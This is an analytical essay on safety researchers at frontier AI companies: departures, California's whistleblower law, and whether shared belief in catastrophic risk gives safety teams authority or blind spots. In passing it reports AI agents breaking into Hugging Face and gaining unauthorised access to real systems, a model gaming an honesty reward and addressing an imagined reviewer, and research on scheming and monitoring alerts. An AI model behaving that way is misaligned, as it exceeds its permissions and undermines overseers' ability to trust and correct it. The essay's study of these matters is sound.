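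Five of the letter's 13 signers still worked for one of the companies. Four of them, all at OpenAI, stayed anonymous, and the fifth, Neel Nanda of DeepMind, gave his name. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticized the group for offering few details about what the companies had done wrong. People keeping a promise of confidentiality would be this vague, but so would people with a strong feeling and no particular incident to report, and a reader can't tell from the letter which explanation is right.

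### California's whistleblower law

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, bars frontier AI companies from using contracts or retaliation to stop some employees from reporting danger to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate, according to the text published by FindLaw. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law's safety rules, or that a catastrophic risk from its work poses a "specific and substantial danger".

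The law's definition of catastrophe includes much smaller harms than those that worry most alignment researchers. Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* (2025) gives the threshold as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than a billion dollars in damage. But the danger has to be specific, so Leike's general complaint about OpenAI's safety culture would probably not qualify, while a report that a named model had helped a tester make nerve gas probably would.

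Protection also depends on the person's job. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that any employee is protected when reporting a breach of the law, but only "covered employees" are protected when reporting a danger that breaks no rule. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, a definition the institute finds ambiguous. Most safety teams would seem to qualify, but an engineer who trains models and notices something alarming might not. People employed outside California under other laws do not qualify.

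Legislators weakened the bill before passing it. Their changes included removing contractors from the whistleblower protections, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, argues that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

Companies must also run an anonymous reporting process, give the person who made a report monthly updates on the investigation, and send summaries to officers and directors every quarter, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* adds that a director accused in a report doesn't receive the summary.

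SB 53 delivers part of what the *Right to Warn* signers wanted, but it doesn't list newspapers or independent evaluators among the recipients of protected disclosures. Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, says he was dismissed for how he communicated with METR, an outside evaluator. Even if he was reporting a danger, SB 53 might not have protected him.

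A lawsuit may bring out facts that neither side will publish. Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings* reports that a former xAI engineer sued the company in California in 2026, claiming it had fired him for repeatedly raising concerns about safety, bias and other risks in its chatbot Grok. His claim is one side of the dispute, but a judge can order the company to produce documents.

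Outsiders still can't take public silence as a sign of contentment, but the law has created a better reason for it. Someone who left a Californian company in 2023 may have kept quiet for fear of losing their shares, while a person who says nothing now may already have reported a danger to the Attorney General and be waiting for an answer.

### Where people went and what became of their work

A leaver's next job can be better evidence of why they left than a farewell message, because taking it involves a sacrifice or at least a commitment. Leike, Schulman, Markov and Steven Bills all went from OpenAI to Anthropic. They evidently still thought it right to work for a frontier company, and either objected to OpenAI or preferred Anthropic's offer. Coxon said he was leaving the industry, which fits an objection to the whole AI race.

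SignalFire found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way, and nearly 11 times as likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic as the reverse. Safety may have been one attraction, but these engineers mostly build products and train models. Anthropic was also growing faster and so had more jobs to offer.

Employees can leave for ordinary reasons. Nolan interviewed three current and two former DeepMind employees, who attributed departures to large cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, frustration with Google's position in the AI race, poor morale, and the appeal of shares in companies about to go public. Zeki found that 25 percent of the researchers and engineers who had left DeepMind in the previous year went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI. The count of departures would include someone who moved to Meta for twice the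 salary, even though that move is not evidence of how DeepMind views catastrophic risk.

If a company has lost interest in a problem, its work on that problem should decline along with the headcount. Kokotajlo told Goldman that some of the people who stayed at OpenAI after the superalignment team ended had moved to teams where they could pursue similar projects. The loss of research was therefore probably smaller than one would infer from the departures and the end of the team.

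Published papers are a slow and sometimes misleading guide to whether safety work continues after people leave. Two superalignment papers appeared after OpenAI had dissolved the team, so an outsider who counted publications that summer would have thought the work was flourishing. Better evidence would be experiments that began after the departures and a named person who is now responsible for the work. After David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in October 2026, for example, one could check whether the next few launch reports describe failed tests in as much detail as the 12 he oversaw.

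### Who stayed

Departures can make the remaining team look healthier. On a team of ten researchers, four might think their company is taking too many risks. If three of those four resign, agreement with the company's approach rises from 60 percent to 86 percent, even though nobody has changed their mind. The next staff survey will probably show higher morale as well.

An outsider should therefore ask whether the people who used to object are still there and still objecting. Four anonymous OpenAI employees signed the *Right to Warn* letter, which shows that some critics had stayed after that spring's departures. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger while continuing to lead safety teams at Anthropic. Their statements are better evidence of tolerance because they used their names.

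Replacements can also hide a loss. If OpenAI had hired 14 people for AGI safety in September 2024, the group would have been back to 30, but nearly half of its members would have needed months to learn the codebase and learn whom to ask for compute. A headcount doesn't show this turnover, so a company that wants outsiders to trust its figures could report how many of the safety staff it employed on January 1 were still doing safety work there on December 31.

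### What keeps safety staff

In his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people respond when an organisation gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and argue, which he called voice. Managers listen partly because the people arguing might leave. But if leaving is very easy, the people who care most about quality tend to go first, and the organisation loses the critics it most needs. Loyalty can keep them there long enough to argue.

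Safety researchers at frontier companies can leave easily because several rich competitors want to hire them, so their employers have to make it worthwhile to stay and argue. The reasons people gave for leaving suggest how, but they come only from those who chose to speak, and researchers who left over something ordinary, such as a dull manager, have little reason to say so publicly.

Leike's complaint about compute suggests that a company would do better to promise a quarter of the compute OpenAI promised and deliver it every month. The resources people need also depend on their job. An alignment researcher may want compute, while someone in Robinson's position mainly needs more time between receiving a model and publishing the report on it.

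Freedom to publish matters to many researchers because their reputation, and so their next job, depends on their papers. Miles Brundage cited limits on publishing as one of his reasons for leaving OpenAI in 2024. Nolan, citing the Financial Times, reports that DeepMind has also tightened its rules, with a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers, and that this made it harder to publish work that could expose weaknesses in products. Finding such weaknesses is the main job of many safety researchers. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, noticed that DeepMind's recruitment problems coincided with the stricter rules, but DeepMind was also turning towards products in those years, so the timing is weak evidence that the rules caused the problems. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing.

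A company can't let staff publish everything, since some papers would help competitors or people planning an attack. But it could set a deadline for reviewers and require them to name the secret they want to protect, so that they couldn't block a paper just because it would embarrass the company.

Staff also want their objections heard. Kokotajlo said that people at OpenAI who focused on AGI safety were "being increasingly marginalized". Caitlin Kalinowski, who objected to the process behind OpenAI's Pentagon agreement, might have stayed if an executive had delayed the decision long enough to answer her. SB 53 requires monthly updates on anonymous reports, and that would be a reasonable standard for open disagreements too. Ruth, the invented bank-security expert, can accept losing an argument about a release if someone with the power to stop it has read her evidence and told her why it didn't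 persuade them, but if she never wins one, she will conclude that the hearings are only a formality.

A hearing doesn't help people who are afraid to ask for one, as some at OpenAI may be since the October 2026 dismissals. An engineer who expects to be punished for raising a concern has a strong reason to keep quiet until another company makes an offer.

Pay also keeps people, which makes retention rates harder to interpret because a researcher waiting for shares to vest is counted the same as a loyal one. SignalFire's *What startups can learn from Anthropic's 80% talent retention rate* (2025), an article made with Anthropic's recruiter Nick Lewis, attributes the company's rate mainly to belief in its mission. Lewis says Anthropic will turn away even top candidates who don't share that mission, and he also credits regular question sessions with leaders and anonymous feedback forums. He has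 an obvious interest in this account, and Anthropic's shares were becoming very valuable at the same time.

The two explanations predict different outcomes once Anthropic's staff can sell their shares. If people were staying for the money, many will leave soon afterwards. If the safety teams stay while engineers with similar holdings elsewhere in the company leave, that will be better evidence for Lewis's explanation than the 80 percent retention figure.

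## Whether shared conviction gives a safety team authority

Safety researchers who stay at a frontier company to argue for safety need some way to influence its decisions. A few have formal authority, meaning power written into a role, such as a veto over a release, a budget or a reporting line to the board. The rest rely on informal authority, the influence that comes from expertise, usefulness, allies or the threat of leaving. The events of 2026 suggest that a team's shared belief in catastrophic risk can add to its informal authority, mostly when that belief spreads well beyond the team. Companies seem to grant formal authority for other reasons.

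### Who can delay a release

Under the companies' written policies, senior people outside the safety teams hold most of the power. OpenAI's chief executive makes the decision, while Anthropic's chief executive shares it with the Responsible Scaling Officer. That job went to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires a corporate governance body to approve the safety case before Google widely releases a model with certain dangerous capabilities. Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder, leads one such body, the AGI Safety Council.

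| Company | Who decides | Check on the decision | Delays the company has disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Chief executive or a delegate | The board can reverse it | Paused some training in summer 2026, shelved GPT-6.1 Astra that October |
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board approves changes to the policy | Froze changes to training environments in April 2026, paused some of them that summer |
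| Google DeepMind | A governance body such as the AGI Safety Council | Not specified in the framework | Little made public |

OpenAI and Anthropic have not named the person who first asked for each delay, so outsiders can't tell how often a delay began with a safety team's request. Kaplan signed the July 2026 statement on pacing AI development, which suggests at least one person with formal authority shares the safety teams' worries. But he was a founder before he became Responsible Scaling Officer, and a junior researcher with the same worries has no vote.

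Written powers also fail if nobody submits the decision to the people who hold them. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified in a video deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company that Sam Altman had told her the legal team had cleared a new model to bypass the internal safety board, which reviewed models before release. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that when a lawyer asked whether she believed Altman was telling the truth, she said no. Murati now runs a competing company, but she was under oath. A safety board can't block a model it never sees, however strongly its members feel. A rule that no model ships without the board's signature would help it more than shared conviction would.

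### What conviction can add

If five safety researchers make five different recommendations, an executive can choose the most convenient one. People who share a view of the risk can more easily agree on one recommendation and keep repeating it.

Safety researchers who share a conviction may also be easier to believe, because they accept financial losses for it. Jacob Coxon gave up his Anthropic equity when he resigned. A researcher who stays can do the same on a smaller scale, for example by asking for a delay that will cost her a bonus.

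The mechanism people mention most is the threat to resign, which works only if giving in would save the company more than it costs. Suppose a safety team has 25 members, losing each one costs the company $2 million in recruitment and lost work, and the delay the team wants costs $30 million. If managers expect 5 people to resign over a refusal, refusing costs $10 million and they will refuse. If the team's conviction makes 20 resignations likely, refusing costs $40 million and the team gets its delay. But if 12 of those 20 would soon leave anyway, giving in keeps only 8 people, which saves $16 million, and managers will refuse. The threat therefore depends on members being willing to stay if they win. If the delay costs $300 million, managers will refuse even if the whole team would resign, because losing all 25 members would cost $50 million.

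OpenAI's staff made a much larger threat in November 2023, after the board, which had the strongest formal power in the company, fired Altman. The former board member Helen Toner testified about a pattern of behaviour involving his honesty and "his resistance of board oversight", as Click2Houston (2026) reports. Nearly all the staff signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board reversed its decision, and it soon did. Ilya Sutskever signed too, although he had voted for the dismissal. He testified in 2026 that he was trying to keep the company from being destroyed, according to Fortune (2026).

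The threat to resign worked because about 91 percent of the staff made it, though Harrison Dupré notes that Microsoft, a key investor, also intervened. The superalignment team had about 25 people, roughly 3 percent of the company, so its members would have had far less effect if they had resigned together. The employees who defeated the board also had many motives, including friendship and the value of their shares, so the episode is better evidence that numbers give employees power than that shared belief does.

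### The jackass trophy

Conviction may also attract allies. In May 2026, Joshua Achiam testified about a case from early in his career, before he led OpenAI's Mission Alignment team.

In February 2018, Musk told a meeting of roughly 50 to 60 OpenAI employees that he was leaving (The American Bazaar, 2026). He said Tesla would speed up its AI work, and he wanted to overtake Google's DeepMind faster than OpenAI was managing to. Several safety staff asked what would happen if he started a race to build AGI. Achiam, who had joined as an intern the year before, called such a race an "unsafe proposition". By his account, Musk grew defensive and called him a jackass (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*).

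Two colleagues, Dario Amodei and David Luan, then gave Achiam a small gold statue of the back half of a donkey, inscribed "Joshua Achiam, never stop being a jackass for safety." WIRED's *OpenAI Brings Its Ass to Court* reports that a lawyer for OpenAI handed the statue to the judge, who was reluctant to keep it as evidence. The jury never saw it. Musk had testified that he might have called an employee a jackass but would not have meant it offensively.

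Achiam told the court that the trophy mattered to him because it showed his colleagues agreed that people should stand up to the powerful. When senior people like Amodei publicly approve, everyone else learns that asking a blunt question won't end a career. This approval confers real informal authority and requires almost nothing from the company.

But Musk was already leaving when Achiam challenged him, and the plan in dispute was for another company. Achiam's colleagues might have been less amused if he had interrupted a launch. OpenAI also promoted the story when it was useful. Altman told The Wall Street Journal in 2023 that "this is the stuff that culture gets made out of", and in 2026 the company's lawyers wanted to use the statue against Musk. By then OpenAI had disbanded Achiam's team, and he left two months after testifying. Despite his principled objection, he had done well financially,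 selling at least $10 million of shares and keeping shares worth tens of millions more.

### What conviction can cost

A team can lose influence by warning too often. Suppose one model in ten has a serious flaw. One tester is so worried about AI that he recommends delaying 95 percent of the flawed models and 80 percent of the sound ones. His objection should raise managers' estimate of the chance that a model is flawed from 10 percent to only about 12 percent. A second tester recommends delaying 80 percent of the flawed models and 10 percent of the sound ones, so her objection should raise the estimate to about 47 percent.

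Suppose a tester who fears that AI will cause human extinction misses only 1 flawed model in 20 but often flags sound ones, while a second tester misses 4 in 20 but raises fewer false alarms. Managers will reasonably pay more attention to the second tester. If delays do little harm and failures do a great deal, the company may need the first tester's caution, but he will have trouble getting anyone to act on it unless he can show them the flaw. Not everyone who shares his fear will raise as many false alarms, and a tester without it can also raise them to protect himself. The risk of a team being known for its shared conviction is that colleagues will assume they know its findings too.

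Executives may also start to doubt the team's loyalty. Leopold Aschenbrenner says an OpenAI lawyer asked him in 2024 whether the superalignment team was loyal to the company. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 had close ties to outside safety groups, which helped them do their jobs but may have made managers trust them less. Outside allies can give a team more influence over the public while weakening its influence inside the company.

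Resignation has a similar drawback, because people who leave can no longer argue from inside the company or threaten to quit. After Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI, the argument about compute continued without the two people best placed to win it.

### The July 2026 letter

Many of these mechanisms appear in *Pacing the Frontier*, published on July 28, 2026. Its signatories wrote that leading companies believed they were close to automating AI research. They said society might need "the option to buy time", but each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked only that the US government support international work on tools to pace automated AI development.

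A copy of *Pacing the Frontier* saved on the first day has 1,134 signatures, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, later recorded 1,324. Anthropic had more than 2,500 employees, so at most about a fifth signed on the first day, even though their chief executive had signed. The signatories worked in sales, recruitment and robotics as well as research. Almost a quarter of the first-day signatories (267) were anonymous. Some may have disliked publicity, and others may have doubted that their employer's approval would last.

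*More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help* (Nolan, 2026) reports that executives at rival companies signed alongside their staff, including Amodei and Kaplan of Anthropic, Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen of OpenAI, and Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. Their support made the letter hard to dismiss as the work of a faction, but it also made the letter a weak example of staff putting pressure on their bosses. The signatories did not ask their employers to do anything. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, went further in a personal comment on *Pacing the Frontier*, saying he wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily before the government got involved.

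The letter's clearest effect was to make the idea of pacing respectable. By mid-August all the frontier companies had adopted the word, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On August 31 Anthropic cited the letter and called for a lawful, verifiable mechanism for coordinated pacing "as soon as possible". In early September Pachocki published an essay supporting a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules (Fortune, 2026), and Amodei's essay followed on September 12. Both men had signed the letter, so they may have been planning to say these things anyway. But calling for a slowdown is less risky for an executive who knows that his rivals' chief scientists agree with him.

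An earlier letter had relied on the same effect. In it, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees urged limits on military AI while the government was reportedly offering their companies an arrangement that Anthropic had rejected. They wrote that the strategy of dividing the companies "only works if none of us know where the others stand", according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. This was a harder test of their authority than asking a government for help, because they were asking their own employers to give something up. OpenAI still made its agreement with the Pentagon, though the staff may have influenced the limits that the company said it contained.

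### Why OpenAI paused training

OpenAI paused some of its training that summer, the first time it had done so over safety, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), immediately after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when it announced these measures on August 18. It began training its next big model ten days later.

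The break-in explains the timing and scope of OpenAI's restrictions better than staff pressure does. The first restrictions probably came before the letter, and the signatories were themselves partly reacting to the break-in. OpenAI stopped the kind of work that had gone wrong, in which agents use tools and run code, whereas the signatories had worried about the automation of AI research in general. If OpenAI had mainly been trying to satisfy them, it would probably have limited the use of AI in its own research.

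OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". That is hard to reconcile with its own post, which lists the Hugging Face incident first of two developments that made the work urgent. The second was a finding on August 7 that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking ability in the company's Preparedness Framework. Forlini reports that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development at that level.

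This is the best evidence that a written rule can matter. OpenAI had failed to rule out that Astra was so dangerous, but had not proved that it was. Without a threshold, an executive could have asked for more proof while training went on. Staff who had worked on the framework years before, when these dangers were hypothetical, gave their successors a rule to cite. But OpenAI announced at the same time that it was rewriting the framework, so a rule can lose its force soon after someone uses it.

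Law seems to have played a smaller part. Axios describes the federal review of new models as voluntary and its details as unpublished. California's SB 53 does require large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. That would have made it riskier for OpenAI to ignore its own threshold, but the company did not give this as a reason.

Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought OpenAI was making a legitimate effort, and told Axios that without a pause even more of its researchers would leave. The company had recently lost its head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, as well as Johannes Heidecke, Achiam and Sandhini Agarwal, who had all led safety work. None of these departures is known to have been a protest about training, and Freedman was an outsider, but his explanation for the pause is consistent with the incident. Dan Shipper, chief executive of the software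 and media company Every, said in Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) that researchers were worried because the problem was "more long-term and widespread" than they had first thought. The break-in may have convinced many people who had never worked on safety of the danger, and a threat to leave is far stronger when they join it.

The pause was expensive, so it is better evidence of sincerity than an essay. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring would add about 20 percent to the computing cost of the activity it covers. Heath (2026), in *Will Anthropic slow down?*, thought that a publicly traded company that did the same could expect a strong market reaction. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public, so safety staff may soon need to persuade investors too.

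### Pauses at Anthropic

According to Axios, Anthropic said in mid-August that the safeguards in its risk report made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary. Two weeks later, it disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused higher-risk training environments on unreleased models for several weeks, and had paused cybersecurity evaluations after its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Both statements can be true, since a company can pause some of a model's training and evaluations without stopping all work on the model.

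The incidents again explain the summer pauses. But Anthropic had interrupted its work twice before that, without pressure from a public scandal. In February it discarded three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even when the task mentioned no reviewer, and was earning a reward meant for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. In April Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month because it was building them faster than staff could check them. Reviewers flagged more than a tenth of the environments for faults, and each had to pass a new review before it could be used for training again.

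These cases suggest that technical staff can stop work when they bring evidence other engineers can inspect. Colleagues had several reasons to agree, because a model that flatters an imaginary reviewer is both a safety problem and an embarrassing product. Someone with no opinion about extinction risk from AI could have made the case just as well.

Anthropic's security team gained more authority that month. It directed a company-wide effort to strengthen defences that took priority over other work, including research, where necessary. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers left model training for a time to help. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work. The security team was protecting the company's most valuable secrets as well as the public. An alignment team would have a harder time getting 150 engineers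 to prepare for a danger five years away.

All this comes from Anthropic, which has reason to present its record well. But it admits that the new controls sometimes failed because human reviewers dismissed real problems as false alarms and left faulty environments in use. Formal authority to stop something has little effect if the person who holds it keeps letting problems through.

### Anthropic's dropped pause commitment

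On February 24, 2026, Anthropic published a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy without its earlier promise to halt development if its models outpaced its safety procedures. Explaining the change, the company said it had hoped the industry would reach a consensus on the risks, but it had not (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). The company also argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the world could be less safe.

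This is the argument for staying at a frontier company, applied to the whole company. A person can sincerely believe it and still think the risk is very high. So hiring for mission doesn't ensure that staff will defend a pause commitment. It may even fill the company with people who think that falling behind would be a disaster and that the commitment is naive.

Critics of this reasoning, such as Geoffrey Irving, reply that a company can slow down without stopping. Toner welcomed OpenAI's August pause and made a related point about it. In her view, pacing means that companies take enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, without deciding in advance how long the delay will be.

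The promise also mattered inside the company. Until February, a researcher who wanted to stop when the executives didn't could cite a written commitment. After that, she had to persuade them that stopping was wise. Her informal authority might have been as great as before, but she no longer had a formal rule to rely on if her arguments failed.

Anthropic can fairly answer that it later froze and paused a good deal of work without the old promise. It lost time by doing so while its competitors kept going, but the freezes and pauses were partial and short, and the company chose when each would end. The old commitment was for a situation in which stopping would be much more painful, and nothing by the end of the summer had tested what Anthropic would do then.

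### Influence through usefulness

Some safety researchers try to gain influence by making themselves useful. In his 2025 essay *Ten people on the inside*, Buck Shlegeris, who runs the nonprofit Redwood Research, imagines a company where only about ten employees take the danger of misaligned AI seriously. He supposes that their colleagues will tolerate very little inconvenience, so the ten have to find measures that are cheap and easy to adopt. Threatening to resign would achieve little there, but within a month the company might adopt a monitoring tool that also catches ordinary software bugs.

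Anthropic's training environments show how this can work. A model that learns to cheat in training may harm people later, and it also writes worse code for customers, so the staff who train models have their own reasons to stop the cheating. Anthropic says its alignment and reinforcement learning teams now work together on the environments. Colleagues are more likely to listen to bad news from someone who has already fixed a problem for them.

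Ruth, the invented bank-security expert who thinks a worldwide catastrophe very unlikely, would be good at this. She has spent ten years persuading bankers to spend money on security flaws they couldn't see, and she knows that it helps to propose a fix when she reports a problem. A believer can learn the same habits, but not from conviction alone, and someone who thinks product teams are reckless may find it hard to hide.

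Being useful gives a safety team influence over how the company builds things, but much less over whether it should build them. A team that depends on goodwill may also avoid raising an objection serious enough to exhaust it. After three years of helpful repairs, the team could be well liked but never have had a launch delayed at its request.

### When conviction helps

Conviction seems to increase a safety team's informal authority when its members object selectively, bring evidence that sceptical colleagues can check, and would be glad to stay if the company listened. It helps most when people outside the team share its worry, as many did by the summer of 2026. A small group of believers in a company that thinks them eccentric will probably gain more authority by being useful than through their conviction.

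Formal authority has come mainly from incidents, written thresholds and dangers to the company's own interests. But conviction may affect how people use that authority. Under OpenAI's new rules, the monitoring system alerts the safety, security and research teams when an agent seems likely to have crossed a critical security boundary. Fortune (2026) describes an automatic pause if nobody resolves the alert within 30 minutes. OpenAI's own wording leaves the decision to the teams, which "are expected to pause the activity" if they can't establish that the alert is a false alarm.

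An engineer may have half an hour to decide whether to interrupt an expensive training run over an alert that could be a false alarm. Someone who thinks the danger is real has more reason to stop the run, though a conscientious sceptic would stop it too. Either of them will hesitate if the last person who stopped a run for a false alarm had to apologise for it. A candidate for such a job should ask who can pause a run, who can restart it over the objection of the person who paused it, and what happened to the last person who paused one unnecessarily.

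## Whether shared conviction narrows a safety team's outlook

A shared belief in catastrophic risk can help a safety team agree on what to recommend, but critics worry that it also gives members the same blind spots. The team may study too few kinds of harm, accept evidence for its main fear too readily, or miss objections that outsiders would raise. These are separate failures, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

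### Signs of each failure

An auditor could check whether a team studies too few harms by listing everything that went wrong with the company's models in a year, from fraud to agents escaping their test environments, and counting how many of these problems the team had tested for beforehand. A low count would be most worrying if the missed problems had something in common, such as hurting users without threatening the company's control of its models. But a team that studies only loss of control isn't neglecting fraud if another team has that job.

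Giving evidence of risk too much weight is harder to detect, because a high estimate of the risk may be correct. A better sign is how far people change their estimates when they get new evidence. Suppose a model deletes its own logs during a test, and that a model with a hidden aim might do this 60 percent of the time, while one that had misread its instructions might do it 30 percent of the time. A researcher who had put the chance of a hidden aim at 10 percent should then raise it to 18 percent. A colleague who also started at 10 percent, but treats the deletion as five times as likely under a hidden aim, will raise hers to 36 percent. After three independent results like this, the researcher will be at 47 percent and the colleague at 93 percent.

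An auditor could look for this bias by describing the same experiment to the whole team, but telling half of them that the result was alarming and half that it was reassuring. If those who were told it was reassuring find many more flaws in the method, the team is judging evidence by its conclusion.

To check for missed objections, the team could give a draft to competent people from other fields and count the serious points it had never considered. A long list of points the team already knew would only show that the outsiders were new to the subject.

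### How the safety community forms its views

Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) wrote the fullest academic study of the field's habits, *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. They examined web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They argue that people interested in effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with limited money and time), existential risk and the long-term future have merged into one community. In their account, the community's recruitment and research reinforce each other, and its moral convictions are fused with what it claims to know.

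The study opens with an imagined student who joins a reading group, finds the forums, decides to work on AI risk and takes a job building language models. If a company hires ten people like this, they will all have read much the same things. Hiring for fit may make them more likely to stay, but it probably won't add much to what the group knows.

But Ahmed and colleagues described this community in depth without closely examining similar ones. Cancer researchers also share conferences, funders and moral purpose, and people don't generally conclude from this that they are wrong about tumours. The study makes it plausible that safety researchers share blind spots, but it does not measure how often their conclusions are wrong.

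Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that Coefficient Giving, a funder with roots in effective altruism, had given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI. It also reports that researchers in Berkeley, San Francisco and London often live with or date people at the organisations they work with. Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is also its own main funder, so the community has funded at least some criticism of itself.

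The same article suggests how ideas might spread through these ties. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of work on mechanistic interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings) "misguided". He attributed the surge partly to the sentiments of Anthropic's leaders and associated funders. Researchers who study language processing complained that newcomers to interpretability kept reinventing existing methods. An insular team would miss that kind of objection. However, Google DeepMind, which employs some of the best-known people in this area, later pulled back from part of its interpretability work. This suggests that the field can question its favoured approaches.

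The sharpest criticism of how the field weighs evidence concerns research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues aims its developers don't share. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, compares this research to 1970s attempts to teach apes language. The ape researchers attributed human abilities to their animals, relied heavily on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory of what they were testing. Summerfield and colleagues think researchers who study scheming risk doing the same. In a passage quoted by Transformer, they write that "concerned researchers may be naturally prone to over-interpret" a model's behaviour, and that a small set of overlapping authors wrote most of the papers.

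The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face makes the worry harder to dismiss, but it doesn't show that every earlier paper was right. Researchers would still need a good control experiment to distinguish trying to score higher on a test from following a secret long-term plan.

Companies also push their researchers in the other direction. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that there was "a much, much lower bar" for claims about how good AI would be than for discussing its downsides. If so, a paper that exaggerates danger will meet more resistance before publication than one that exaggerates progress. A frontier company's publications could then be biased towards reassurance overall, even if everyone on its safety team leans towards alarm.

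### Whether fear of extinction displaces present harms

"Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", a June 2023 editorial in *Nature*, argued, as many researchers in AI ethics do, that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms such as biased decisions and disinformation. Such talk also lets companies present themselves as best able to protect everyone from a future disaster.

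Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this claim in three experiments with 10,800 people, published in 2025. Participants read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate effects on society or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern.

That is good evidence that the public can worry about both, but weaker evidence about a safety team, because researchers have limited time. If a team of 20 moves five people from privacy to loss of control, its privacy work shrinks, whatever its members feel about privacy. Nobody has published the figures that would settle this for frontier companies, such as how many staff and how much compute they assign to each kind of harm from year to year.

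Some of the dispute is about who counts as a safety researcher. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend the view that any project aiming to prevent or reduce harm from AI belongs to the field, though they find that researchers and organisations often talk as though the field were narrower. Under this broad view, work on bias or privacy would compete on its merits with work on loss of control. A company could adopt the broad view for its budget while still letting individual teams specialise.

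At OpenAI, safety staff have worked on mental health as well as catastrophic risk, and Zoë Hitzig resigned over advertising. So the company employed people with a range of worries, though they may not have been able to get anything done about them. The evidence of narrow coverage is stronger for particular teams, such as Shah's at DeepMind, which says it was probably late to some work on present systems.

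### Disagreement among people who know the arguments

People who agree that AI is dangerous can still disagree about much else. Evan Hubinger and Jacob Coxon, for example, agreed about the danger but disagreed about whether to stay at Anthropic. Disagreement about the danger itself may be rarer on safety teams, partly because informed sceptics are hard to find. In 2025 Severin Field published a survey of 111 AI experts, who fell into two broad groups. One group saw AI as a controllable tool, and the other saw it as an agent that might escape control. Only 21 percent of the experts had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as avoiding shutdown. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with such concepts.

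A company that advertises for someone who doubts the risk will mostly hear from people who have never studied it. This may be because learning the arguments makes people worried, or because people who are already worried are more likely to learn them. An informed sceptic like Ruth, the invented bank-security expert, would be rare.

Discussion alone doesn't seem to bring the two sides to agreement. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute convened 22 people, half worried about AI risk and half sceptical. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 percent. They spent weeks reading and arguing, but neither side moved far towards the other. Of the questions they found that would be answered by 2030, the best was expected to narrow the gap by only about 1 percentage point.

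This result counts against the simplest version of groupthink. If the worried people had just never heard a good objection, weeks with able opponents should have shifted their views. But the sceptics' views didn't shift either, so both groups may have been stubborn.

### What experiments on groups found

The psychologist Irving Janis made "groupthink" famous in *Victims of Groupthink* (1972). He studied American foreign-policy failures such as the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion, and argued that close-knit groups under stress value agreement so highly that they stop examining alternatives. He contrasted these failures with successes such as the handling of the Cuban missile crisis. Janis knew how each case had ended before he analysed it, which made it easy to find symptoms of groupthink in the failures.

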